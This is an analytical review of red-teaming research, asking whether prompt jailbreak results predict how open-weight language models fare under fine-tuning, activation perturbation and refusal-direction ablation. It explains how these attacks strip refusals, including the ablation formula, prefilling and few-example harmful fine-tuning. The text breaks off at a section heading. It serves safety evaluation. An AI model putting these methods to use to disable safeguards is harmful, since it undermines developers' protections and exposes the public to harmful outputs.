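# Do prompt-level red-teaming results predict behaviour under fine-tuning and activation attacks?

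## Prompts, activations and weights as places to attack a model

Red-teaming means attacking an AI model on purpose, usually before its release, to find out what harmful behaviour other people could get from it. Most red-teaming of language models uses prompts. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, either by writing them or by having a program search for them. This method suits a model that outsiders can reach only through its developer's service, but anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the weights), run the model in private and change it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, use the term tampering attack for any attack that alters a model's weights or its activations, the internal values computed while it runs.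 Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found no tampering results in the technical reports of most frontier open-weight models. The only exception they knew of was OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which there were reports of adversarial fine-tuning tests from before the release.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tries several hundred jailbreaks on a chat model, which refuses every time, so the developer publishes the weights. Someone downloads them, briefly trains the model on examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and uploads the new version. It now answers plain harmful requests without a jailbreak. The developer's test may have been sound, but it only measured how one fixed set of weights responded to inputs, and the attacker changed the weights.

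In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. At least one tampering attack succeeded against each model while leaving it with at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

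Part of the explanation is how developers build refusal into a model. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, from a very large body of text. Developers then train it to refuse, using examples of safe responses, human ratings of its answers, or ratings that another model produces from a written set of principles. *Depth Charge* (2026) describes the intended effect as a bias towards rejecting unsafe prompts, for example by making stock refusals highly probable when the request is harmful. This training does not necessarily remove what the model learned in pretraining.

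A language model's software splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding vector, a list of thousands of numbers, for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer takes the current vector (the activation, written h below) and adds another vector to it. The running total is called the residual stream. The model uses its final value to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An attacker can choose the input tokens, alter h during the computation, or change the weight matrices, written W, that the layers use.

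| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attack | The text of the request | A chat window or programming interface; some automated searches also need the weights of this model or a similar one |
| Prefilling | The first words of the model's answer | A local copy, or a service that lets users write in the answer's position |
| Latent perturbation | Embeddings or hidden activations while the model runs | The weights, with the ability to compute gradients |
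| Refusal ablation | One direction in the activations, or the matching part of the weights | The weights and a view of the activations; no gradients |
| Harmful or benign fine-tuning | The weights | The weights, or a service that fine-tunes models for customers |

### Attacks through text

Prompt attacks differ mainly in who or what searches for the prompt. People write some by hand. In other methods, a second language model proposes a prompt, receives the target's response and proposes another. A third approach uses the target's gradients to estimate which token substitutions will make it more likely to comply. The best-known example is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). A gradient measures how a small change in the input would change the output, and computing it requires the model's weights, so the attacker must run GCG on a model whose weights they hold. The output is text, which the attacker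 can then enter into a different model. Some searches look for one string that works on any request, while others optimise a new string for each request and usually succeed more often.

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and leaves the model to continue. This can work because each new token depends on everything before it, including the part of the answer already written. If training has mainly raised the probability of a refusal at the start, an answer that starts differently can continue past the point where the refusal would have come. Prefilling leaves the weights and activations alone, so it is not tampering by the definition above. It is not quite a prompt attack either, because an ordinary chat window doesn't let users write in the model's turn. Some developers treat it as a separate threat. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to keep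 refusing even after a harmful reply had begun, and Che and colleagues later included that model in their attacks.

### Perturbing activations

In a latent perturbation, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adds a vector δ to an activation h. To find δ, the attacker picks a target answer y, typically an opening that agrees to the request, and adjusts δ step by step to minimise the loss L(F(h + δ), y). F is the rest of the model's computation, and L falls as the model gives y a higher probability.

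Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) carried out this attack at the embedding layer in *Soft Prompt Threats*. After the request, they added vectors that did not have to match any token in the vocabulary. They set no limit on the size of the perturbation, to find the worst the model could do. Attacks optimised for a single request succeeded at some point on at least 99.4% of requests for each of the four chat and safety models tested.

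Che and colleagues did limit δ, requiring its Euclidean length to stay below a fixed value ε. One version of their attack changed embeddings and another changed a hidden layer. A small δ keeps the activations fairly close to states that the model reaches in normal use, so a successful attack suggests that some ordinary input might have the same effect. An unlimited δ can push the activations into regions that no text would produce, but that doesn't matter to an attacker who runs the model on their own computer.

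### Removing the refusal direction

Refusal ablation starts from a comparison of averages. The attacker runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones and records the activations at a given layer and token position. Let μ be the mean over the harmful set and ν the mean over the harmless set. The refusal direction is the difference, scaled to length one:

r = (μ − ν) / ‖μ − ν‖

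To ablate it is to subtract from every activation the part that points along r:

h′ = h − r(rᵀh) = (I − r rᵀ)h

In two dimensions, if r = (1, 0) and h = (3, 2), then rᵀh = 3 and h′ = (0, 2). Removing r sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the second unchanged. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, so removing a single direction changes almost nothing else.

An attacker can make the change permanent by editing the weights instead:

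W′ = (I − r rᵀ)W

Since r has length one, rᵀW′ = rᵀW − rᵀW = 0, so the edited matrix can no longer write anything along r. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed that applying this edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and to any output biases, is equivalent to ablating r from the activations at every layer and position. They computed a candidate direction for each layer and several token positions, then kept the one that best removed refusal when ablated and best caused refusal when added, with little other change in behaviour. The method worked on 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, with no further training and no examples of harmful answers. Hobbyists who apply it to published models call it abliteration.

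The formula should be read only as the definition of an attack. The direction depends on which two sets of prompts are used for the averages. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts that a model refused with prompts that it answered, which is a different split from harmful and harmless prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, and *Fool's Gold* (2026) notes that attackers have since developed versions of the attack that remove several directions or remove them only in part.

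### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, which changes W to W + ΔW. In harmful fine-tuning, the examples show an assistant complying with harmful requests. The attacker can update all the weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is ΔW. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 values, which is 1/256 of the matrix's roughly 16.8 million entries.

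An attacker does not always need to hold a model's weights to fine-tune it. OpenAI never published GPT-3.5's weights, but Qi and colleagues (cited by Che and colleagues) undid the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples.

Benign fine-tuning means training on harmless data for an honest purpose, such as adapting a model to a specialist field. It can still weaken refusals. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes repairing this by copying the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights, the reverse of abliteration. Benign fine-tuning usually does less damage than a deliberate attack. For the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues report average harmful compliance of 0.35 after benign fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

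Pruning (deleting weights), storing weights at lower precision and merging two models can also weaken safeguards, but researchers have studied these much less as deliberate attacks.

### What counts as a successful attack

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The easiest way to judge answers is to search them for stock refusal phrases and count any answer without one as a success. Arditi and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether an answer is coherent, or harmful at all, so they also use a classifier model. The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. In one of the comparisons by Schwinn and colleagues, it rose from 68.5% to 100% once they prompted the model with successive versions of the attack and counted any success among them. Two attack success rates are hard to compare unless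 the testers judged answers by the same method and allowed the same number of attempts.

StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests with its own grading method, scores each answer from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0. The grader rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is, then rescales the average to the same 0-to-1 scale. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, Qwen3-4B still refused 15% of the time after malicious tampering, with average ratings of 4.60 for specificity and 4.51 for convincingness, which gives a score of 0.85 × 0.89, or about 0.76. The score combines how often the model complied with how good its answers were, so 0.76 does not mean that the attack worked on 76% of requests.

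The mixture can make a difference in answer quality look like a difference in resistance. After malicious tampering, the very small Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84, but they refused at almost the same rate, 12% and 10%. The small model scored lower because it wrote worse answers.

An attack that makes a model more compliant can also make it less capable. When Hossain and colleagues tuned full fine-tuning only to maximise the StrongREJECT score, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. They therefore apply a utility constraint in their main results, counting an attack only if it lowers the MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its original value.

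None of these scores separates a model that refuses from one that lacks the knowledge. Neither gives the correct answer, but ablating the refusal direction can elicit it only from the model that refuses, since ablation adds no knowledge. Researchers measure knowledge with tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The multiple-choice format matters because a model that has to give a single letter may answer where it would refuse an open question, the effect that gives *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* its title. In experiments by Che and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. After unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, one version scored 26%, about what guessing among four options would give.

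Even a score this low could mean either that the model has lost the knowledge or that it still holds the knowledge but no longer produces it on request. Schwinn and colleagues found an example of the second. Their embedding attack recovered far more facts about Harry Potter than direct questions did from a model trained to forget them. If a model never saw the material in pretraining, an attacker has to supply the knowledge, either by training the model further or by putting documents in its context.

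### Which attacks include others

We can compare some sets of attacks without an experiment. Let S(A) be the success of the best attack in a set A. If every attack in A also belongs to a larger set B, then S(A) ≤ S(B), because the best attack in A is also in B.

Every prompt of n tokens corresponds to a sequence of n embedding vectors. An unlimited search over embeddings at the same n positions therefore covers every prompt of that length, along with infinitely many sequences that match no text. The worst behaviour it can find is at least as bad as the worst those prompts can produce.

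A size-limited search, however, covers only the sequences within distance ε of a starting point. Most prompts lie outside that region, so the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also depends on which positions the attack optimises. Schwinn and colleagues left the request unchanged and optimised vectors after it, so their search space includes every possible suffix of the same length but excludes rewordings of the request, longer text, multi-turn conversations and prefills.

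An attacker who holds the weights can leave them unchanged and type a prompt, so their options include every prompt attack. This is true even under a utility constraint, because an unmodified model has lost no ability.

A particular tampering attack has no such guarantee. Arditi and colleagues compared their weight edit with GCG on Llama 2 chat models under the default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. The edit succeeded on 6.9% of requests and GCG on 28.0% on the 13-billion-parameter model, and on 4.4% and 36.0% on the 70-billion-parameter model. A tester who had tried only the edit would have overestimated the models' safety. The comparison slightly favours GCG, which optimised a new string for each request while the edit was the same for all of them. When the researchers dropped the system prompt, as anyone running the model privately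 can, the edit succeeded on 61.0% of requests on the smaller model and 62.9% on the larger. Those higher figures come from changing both the weights and the input, and developers should be concerned with the worst case across attacks that can change both.

Searches also miss the best attack in the set they search. Schwinn and colleagues noticed that their embedding attacks worked less well at the end of the optimisation than at earlier steps. The optimisation minimised the loss on a target opening for the response, which is only a proxy for getting a harmful answer.

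This is why a prompt test can give only a lower bound on the worst case. Che and colleagues remark that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so no tester tries more than a sliver of them. With the same requests and the same scoring throughout,

best prompt found ≤ best prompt that exists ≤ best attack by someone who holds the weights.

If testers find prompts that work on 60% of requests, someone with the weights can succeed on at least 60%. If testers find no prompts that work, that person's success rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

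### Three meanings of "predict"

The statement that prompt results predict tampering results has at least three readings, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

Prediction of *level* means that a low success rate for prompts implies a low success rate for tampering. The developer in the invented case relied on this reading without saying so. Prediction of *ranking* means that whichever of two models better resists prompts also better resists tampering, whatever the actual success rates. Prediction as a *bound* means that one result sets a ceiling on the other. If fine-tuning always does at least as well as the best prompt, a fine-tuning result sets a ceiling on prompt attacks, including those nobody has invented yet, but a prompt result sets no ceiling on fine-tuning.

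Suppose that the best prompts succeed on 1%, 5% and 20% of requests for three models, and that fine-tuning succeeds on 85%, 90% and 95%. The models rank the same under both attacks, and each model's fine-tuning rate is an upper bound on its prompt rate, but the 1% badly underestimates the first model's risk under fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning figures were reversed, the model most resistant to prompts would be the easiest to tamter with, so the ranking would no longer carry over, although the upper bound would still hold.

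Much of the published evidence consists of correlations, which can help predict how models will rank under tampering but are little help in predicting how high their scores will be. Adding 50 percentage points to every tampering score in a study would not change the correlation coefficient.

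## Correlations between attacks across many versions of one model

To test whether different attacks succeed on the same models, Che and colleagues ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each of 74 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Of these, 65 had been trained to forget hazardous biology, and the other nine differ in how firmly they refuse harmful requests.

The paper examines how vulnerable the models are to tampering, and whether tampering attacks, which a developer can run in-house, might give some warning of prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. Most of its statistics address the second question, so they predict prompt results from tampering results. A developer about to release weights usually has the prompt results and needs to predict the effects of tampering.

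### The models and the attacks

The 65 models come from eight unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to do badly on hazardous text while still doing well on ordinary text. RMU (random misdirection for unlearning), RepNoise and RR (representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking) disturb or redirect the activations that hazardous text produces. RMU+LAT adds adversarial perturbations to RMU training. ELM teaches the model to write as if it did not know the subject. PB&J projects the activations in a way that hurts performance mainly on hazardous text. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Che and colleagues saved eight checkpoints (snapshots) at even intervals from each method's training, which makes 64 models, and added a TAR model that TAR's developers had released.

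Since every model started from the same weights, differences in size, architecture or pretraining cannot account for the results. The researchers measured the success of attack j on model i as a gain in accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test of hazardous biology:

gain(i, j) = accuracy of model i after attack j − accuracy of model i before any attack

The prompt attacks were GCG and AutoPrompt, which both use gradients; BEAST, which searches for added text to which the model assigns high probability; PAIR, in which a second language model proposes the wording; and one prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The tampering attacks were separate size-limited perturbations of the embeddings and of a hidden layer, pruning, benign fine-tuning with LoRA, and two adversarial fine-tuning runs on biology text, one with LoRA and one that updated all the weights. The study did not test refusal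 ablation, so it provides no direct evidence about that attack.

Each attack had to work on every question at once, because an attack tailored to a single multiple-choice question could force the model towards the right letter without showing that the model knew the answer. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it rules out strings optimised for a single request, which usually do better.

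The attacks need very different amounts of computation. A forward pass runs the model on an input, and a backward pass computes gradients.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| Handwritten prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding perturbation | 600 | 600 |
| Latent perturbation | 600 | 600 |
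| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Benign, LoRA or full fine-tuning | 1–16 each | 1–16 each |

Che and colleagues conclude that tampering is more efficient than the best prompt attacks. Fine-tuning takes far fewer passes than GCG, although inputs varied in length, so not every pass takes the same compute. But an embedding perturbation is less efficient than BEAST, since it takes about as many forward passes plus 600 backward passes that BEAST doesn't need. Anyone planning a test should know that the most damaging attack in the study, a fine-tuning attack, was also among those that took the least compute.

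### Sixty-five models, but far fewer independent ones

Unlearning can fail by leaving the knowledge in place or by ruining the model. Che and colleagues combined both in an unlearning score, which they used to decide how much each model should count. If M is the original model and M′ the unlearned one, W is accuracy on WMDP-Bio and U is general ability, then

S(M′) = ( [W(M) − W(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)] ) / ( W(M) − 0.25 )

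The 0.25 is the accuracy of random guessing. U is a weighted average of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and AGIEval (a quarter each), and MT-Bench, a test of long written answers (half). A score of 1 means the model has dropped to guessing on hazardous biology and lost nothing else.

For the best RR checkpoint, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 0.70 to 0.26 and U fell by only 0.01, so S = (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or about 0.96. The best TAR checkpoint fell almost as far on WMDP-Bio, to 0.28, but U fell by 0.38 because the model could barely write fluent answers, so S = (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45, or about 0.09. The RR model therefore has roughly ten times the weight of the TAR model in the correlations. This weighting is sensible because few people would want to use or attack a model that can hardly write. It also reduces the influence of early checkpoints that had not yet unlearned much.

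The weighting does not make the checkpoints independent. Che, Casper and colleagues, in *LLM GAT*, the online collection where they released the models, number the files by method and checkpoint, and a model saved at checkpoint 4 is the model from checkpoint 3 after some more training. If an attack works on one, it will probably work on the other for the same reasons. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this situation. With n models in groups of m, and a correlation of ρ between models in the same group, the data carry about as much information as

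n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. For 64 models in groups of eight, n_eff is 14 if ρ is 0.5 and 9 if ρ is 0.9. The paper does not report ρ, but values in that range would not be surprising. With 65 independent models, a correlation of about 0.25 would be enough to rule out chance at the usual 5% level, whereas with nine it would take about 0.67. Che and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote: they print p values next to their correlations but use them only for geometric intuition, not as formal tests.

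Measuring success as a gain in score can inflate the correlation between attacks. Suppose the original model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio, an early checkpoint scores 65%, and a later one scores 25%. Restoring everything would gain 5 points on the early checkpoint and 45 on the later one. Two otherwise unrelated attacks could both gain more on later checkpoints, which would make their results correlate. Giving early checkpoints less weight reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. A correlation across all 65 models can therefore come partly from how long each one had trained, and that part is of little use to someone comparing finished models from different developers.

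### Which attacks succeed on the same models

Across the 65 models, the success of different prompt attacks was strongly correlated, with pairwise correlations ranging from 0.78 to 0.97. Correlations between prompt and tampering attacks, and between different tampering attacks, were generally weaker and more varied. Adding a second or third prompt attack to a test therefore provides less new information than it might appear to, because the added attack mostly succeeds on the same models as the earlier ones.

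Embedding perturbations, latent perturbations, pruning and benign fine-tuning tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks. Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by how similar their results were, which placed pruning and benign fine-tuning next to the gradient-free prompt attacks. The adversarial fine-tuning attacks were separate from the other attacks and also differed considerably from one another. Although LoRA and full fine-tuning both train the model further on similar text, their results were less similar to each other than the results of prompt attacks were to those of latent perturbations.

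Che and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the gains from the eleven attacks on each of the 65 models. Three weighted combinations of these gains accounted for 89% of the variation between models, so a model's eleven results could be reconstructed fairly well from three numbers. The researchers take this as evidence that the attacks exploit models in related ways.

That reading is reasonable, but it does not imply that one attack predicts another. Principal components are uncorrelated with one another by construction. If prompt attacks depended only on one component and fine-tuning only on another, the analysis would still find few dimensions, but prompt results would not predict fine-tuning results. The first component separated the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the rest. The paper describes centring the data and applying the weights, but not rescaling the attacks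 to equal variance. Without rescaling, attacks with large and variable gains dominate the components, and fine-tuning had by far the largest gains.

These findings are less encouraging for a developer with only prompt results than for one worried about new prompts. Correlation is symmetric, so low success for prompt attacks would go with low success for pruning, benign fine-tuning and limited perturbations, which are the milder forms of tampering. But an attacker who holds the weights would choose adversarial fine-tuning, and its connection with prompt attacks was the least dependable.

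### Fine-tuning as a ceiling on prompt attacks

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks (LoRA and full fine-tuning) recovered at least as much accuracy as the best of the five prompt attacks. Che and colleagues propose using fine-tuning as an estimate, erring on the high side, of what unknown prompts could do.

They then checked this on a proprietary prompt attack that most of the team could not access. Team members who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran the attack. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than for the public attacks, although pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with its success. Of the two counts, 60 is probably the more realistic, because a secret attack by a separate team represents unforeseen attacks better than GCG or PAIR does.

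Some design choices favour fine-tuning in this comparison. The number of backward passes suggests that GCG and AutoPrompt had at most 50 rounds of search. Che and colleagues ran several versions of these two attacks, including strings optimised on one model and reused on another, and by default reported the mean result rather than the best. A tester who spent longer on the prompts and kept the best result would have found a smaller difference. This seems unlikely to have reversed the overall result, given the size of the difference on most methods.

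The ceiling is also very loose. The best fine-tuned models came close to the original model's 70%, so for most of the 65 models the ceiling is near the score before unlearning. Predicting that a prompt attack will not beat the original model is safe but not very informative. The ceiling would be useful for a model on which fine-tuning failed, since prompts could then be expected to fail too. Only TAR resisted fine-tuning to that degree, and it had lost its fluency.

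On the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is not one of the 65, the order was reversed. The best prompt attack raised its accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75, while the best tampering attack raised it only to 0.71, because this model had no suppressed knowledge for fine-tuning to restore.

Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering results help a tester who already has some prompt results. They fitted linear regressions that predicted the success of the worst-case prompt attack on each model (the most successful of six, including the Institute's) from the results of a few other attacks. Each time, they fitted the regression without the models from one unlearning method, then tested it on those models. This part of the study deals best with the checkpoint problem, because no regression is tested on a near-copy of a model it was fitted on.

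With three attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the best result from 0.77 to 0.82. These figures appear to be R², the share of variation that a regression explains, because the accompanying chart plots R². The corresponding correlations would be about 0.88 and 0.91, so the improvement is modest. The five sets of three attacks with the smallest prediction errors all combined prompt attacks with at least one tampering attack. Tampering results did not consistently help predict the average prompt attack, which other prompt attacks predicted better.

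Che and colleagues think the experiment understates how much tampering results could add. The two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, correlate at 0.88, so when one is missing the other can largely replace it, but a novel attack might resemble neither. They may well be right, but all of these regressions predict the success of prompt attacks, so none of them measures how well prompt results would predict the success of fine-tuning attacks.

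### Ranking the eight methods by each kind of attack

A developer choosing between safeguards would want to know whether the method that best resists prompt attacks also best resists tampering. The benchmark results allow a small check, because they include the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score for each method. In the table below, rank 1 is the model with the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy after the attack.

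| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Prompt rank | Tampering rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 1 | 7 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 2 | 6 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 3 | 1 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 4 | 5 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 5 | 3.5 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 6 | 2 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 7 | 8 |
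| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 8 | 3.5 |

The rank correlation between the prompt and tampering results is −0.16, though Che and colleagues do not compute it. Of the 28 pairs formed by the eight methods, 11 are in the same order in both sets of results, 16 are in the opposite order, and one is tied under tampering.

RR had the best unlearning score, and the strongest prompt attack raised its accuracy by only 2 percentage points. A tester with only these results would have ranked it near the top, but tampering raised its accuracy by 40 points and it came sixth. RMU came sixth against prompt attacks but second under tampering, where its final accuracy was 0.57, compared with 0.66 for RR.

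If we rank the methods by gain, as the paper does in its main analysis, instead of by final accuracy, the correlation becomes +0.31. RepNoise, TAR and PB&J then tie for first place against prompts, with a gain of one point each. The positive value also depends heavily on gradient difference and TAR, the two methods whose models could hardly write. Without them, the rank correlation is −0.23 for final accuracy and +0.06 for gain.

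None of these values is distinguishable from zero, because with eight models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to pass the usual 5% threshold. A sample this small also cannot rule out a moderately positive relationship. Most of the prompt gains are so small that a handful of questions could change their order. This table does not prove that prompt results rank models backwards, but a developer who used prompt results to choose among these eight methods would have had no good reason to expect the choice to hold up under tampering.

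The difference in the size of the gains is much clearer. Averaged over the eight methods, the best prompt attack gained 4.5 percentage points and the best tampering attack gained 34. Tampering gained at least 30 points on every method except TAR.

### Refusal models, another biology test and the number of steps

Che and colleagues used the same eleven attacks to try to obtain harmful answers from the nine remaining models, which differ in how they refuse, and graded the answers with StrongREJECT. The models include the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, several versions that researchers or hobbyists had trained to refuse more reliably, and one that a hobbyist had trained to comply with everything.

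Across the nine models in this group, there was no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of prompt attacks. Only a strong correlation would have stood out with so few models, so this is weak evidence that there is none. The correlations from the unlearning experiments therefore remain unconfirmed for refusal, the safeguard that most red-teaming tests. Three principal components explained 96% of the variation, but this is less impressive than the 89% among the unlearned models because nine models can differ in at most eight dimensions.

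Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was the uncensored model, which already complied with harmful requests, so it had no safeguard for fine-tuning to remove. The same was true of the original model in the biology experiments.

Tampering attacks were not generally more successful than Cascade, a stronger prompt attack, although their success was correlated with Cascade's. Cascade is a proprietary multi-turn attack provided by Haize Labs, a company that tests AI models. The comparison was uneven because the researchers made each request to the tampered models in a single turn, while Cascade used skilled questioning over several turns on unmodified models. An attacker with the weights could combine tampering with skilled questioning. Testers therefore have reason not to treat any single fine-tuning result as the worst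 case, even for prompt attacks.

Che and colleagues also tried to predict results on a different test, the UK AI Security Institute's own evaluation of dangerous biology capabilities. The models' scores on this test had a correlation of 0.64 with their scores on WMDP-Bio. They used a regression to remove the part of the new scores explained by WMDP-Bio accuracy, then checked whether tampering success on WMDP-Bio predicted the rest. Apart from pruning and benign fine-tuning, the tampering attacks were only weakly related to the remaining variation. They conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks on the same task without being informative about other tasks.

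The choice of test also matters in refusal experiments. Hossain and colleagues compared the rise in StrongREJECT scores under tampering with the rise on three other safety benchmarks and found correlations of 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54. The attacks were the same in each comparison, and only the questions and grading differed. If prompt and tampering results come from different benchmarks, we should expect them to disagree somewhat even when the attacks would rank the models identically.

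The abstract's claim that fine-tuning can undo unlearning within 16 steps needs a qualification, because four of the nine fine-tuning runs in the paper's list of settings for the unlearned models are longer. One is listed at 25 steps and three at 50, each on 400 examples, although the text gives a maximum of 16 steps and 128 examples for all the fine-tuning runs. The 25 may be an error, since the batch size and number of passes through the data listed for that run give 50.

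A narrower form of the claim still holds. Che and colleagues report that one of the listed runs, a single step on 64 examples of biology text without the hazardous material, raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points on six of the eight methods. A single step on harmless text could hardly have taught those models the answers. The paper's stronger statement, that every method that preserved the model's usefulness lost more than 30 points to fine-tuning, may depend on the longer runs. For the refusal models, every listed run takes at most 16 steps.

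### Evidence from other models

Che and colleagues list their use of one base model as a limitation and say that other models may behave differently. Later work extends some of their findings to other models, but mostly not the correlation between prompt attacks and tampering attacks.

Hossain and colleagues attacked models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Their main results include nine tampering attacks but no prompt attacks, so they cannot confirm the correlation. They do suggest that it might be hard to find, because similar scores after tampering leave little difference for a prompt test to predict. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences, the StrongREJECT score after the most successful tampering attack was always between 0.86 and 0.90. Before tampering, the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B scored 0.64 on harmful requests and the base version only 0.31,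 probably because the base version follows instructions poorly. After tampering, their scores differed by at most 0.04.

In preliminary tests by the same researchers, harmful fine-tuning with LoRA produced scores of 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 on the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. These results give no sign that larger models resist this attack better. A developer with no tampering results would do better to assume a high score than to extrapolate from the results of prompt attacks.

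Latent attacks can have the same problem. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks essentially always succeeded, whatever defence the model had. If an attack works on every model, its success rate doesn't vary, so it can't correlate with the results of other attacks. To weaken the attack, the researchers let it change only a fraction of each embedding vector, such as 112 of the 3,584 numbers in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They could not weaken it usefully by limiting the size of the change, because successful attacks had barely changed the length or direction of the vectors. Che and colleagues did limit size and still found differences between models, perhaps because their perturbation had to work on every question at once. So how well the results of latent attacks correlate with those of prompt attacks may depend on how the tester weakens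 the latent attack.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) comes closer to a replication. It tests unlearning methods against prompt attacks and several kinds of fine-tuning, and finds that resistance to jailbreaks aligns closely with resistance to relearning (further training on the subject the model was supposed to forget). Resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks followed a different pattern. After training on three unrelated tasks, RMU models recovered less of the forgotten material than models trained with NPO (negative preference optimisation, another unlearning method), with scores of 0.32 to 0.36 against 0.53 to 0.70. After relearning, RMU models recovered more, with a score of 0.79 against 0.69.

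This study agrees with Che and colleagues that fine-tuning attacks can rank the same models differently, but disagrees about which kind of fine-tuning tracks prompt attacks. In the Llama experiments, benign fine-tuning tracked prompt success more closely than adversarial fine-tuning did, while in this study adversarial fine-tuning tracks jailbreak success more closely. The study suggests that jailbreaks and relearning both use material related to the forgotten subject to bring out worst-case behaviour. If this is right, prompt results would be more useful to a developer of open weights than the Llama experiments imply. The two studies used different unlearning methods and different benign data, and either could account for the conflict. Until someone resolves it, a developer cannot assume that good prompt results carry over to either kind of fine-tuning.

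*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) tests whether measures of how a model's activations fragment after unlearning can predict the success of four attacks, across 44 or 45 unlearning runs. It repeats the analysis on 26 or 27 verified runs, leaving out one at a time to check whether a single model accounts for the correlations. Only the results for in-context learning, an attack that uses material in the prompt, were both stable and statistically significant. Those for GCG were largely stable but not significant, and the paper declines to claim that its measures rank models across attacks. The same check would be worth running on the 65 Llama models, preferably leaving out a whole unlearning method each time.

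Collections of models large enough for a better test already exist. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) subjects 150 unlearned models to relearning and to storage at lower precision in order to compare 20 ways of measuring leftover knowledge. Its robustness tests do not include prompt attacks. Running a few prompt attacks on the same models would test whether their results predict the relearning results, an inference that developers of open-weight models need to make.

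## Tampering with models trained to resist jailbreak prompts

Researchers can test the link more directly than with a correlation by taking a model trained to resist jailbreaks, changing its weights or activations, and checking whether it still refuses harmful requests. If resistance to prompts also brought resistance to tampering, such a model should withstand tampering better than an ordinary one. Researchers have tested four training methods this way: circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, ReFAT and contrastive representation learning. Each has a released version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the original model can serve as the comparison.

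The four methods came after R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence), which trains a model on adversarial strings that GCG finds throughout training. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, attacked a Mistral-7B model trained this way. GCG succeeded on only 7.8% of requests, but PAIR succeeded on 59.9%, not far below its 69.5% on the ordinary model. The newer methods work on activations instead, in the hope that many different jailbreaks produce similar internal states.

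### How the four methods work

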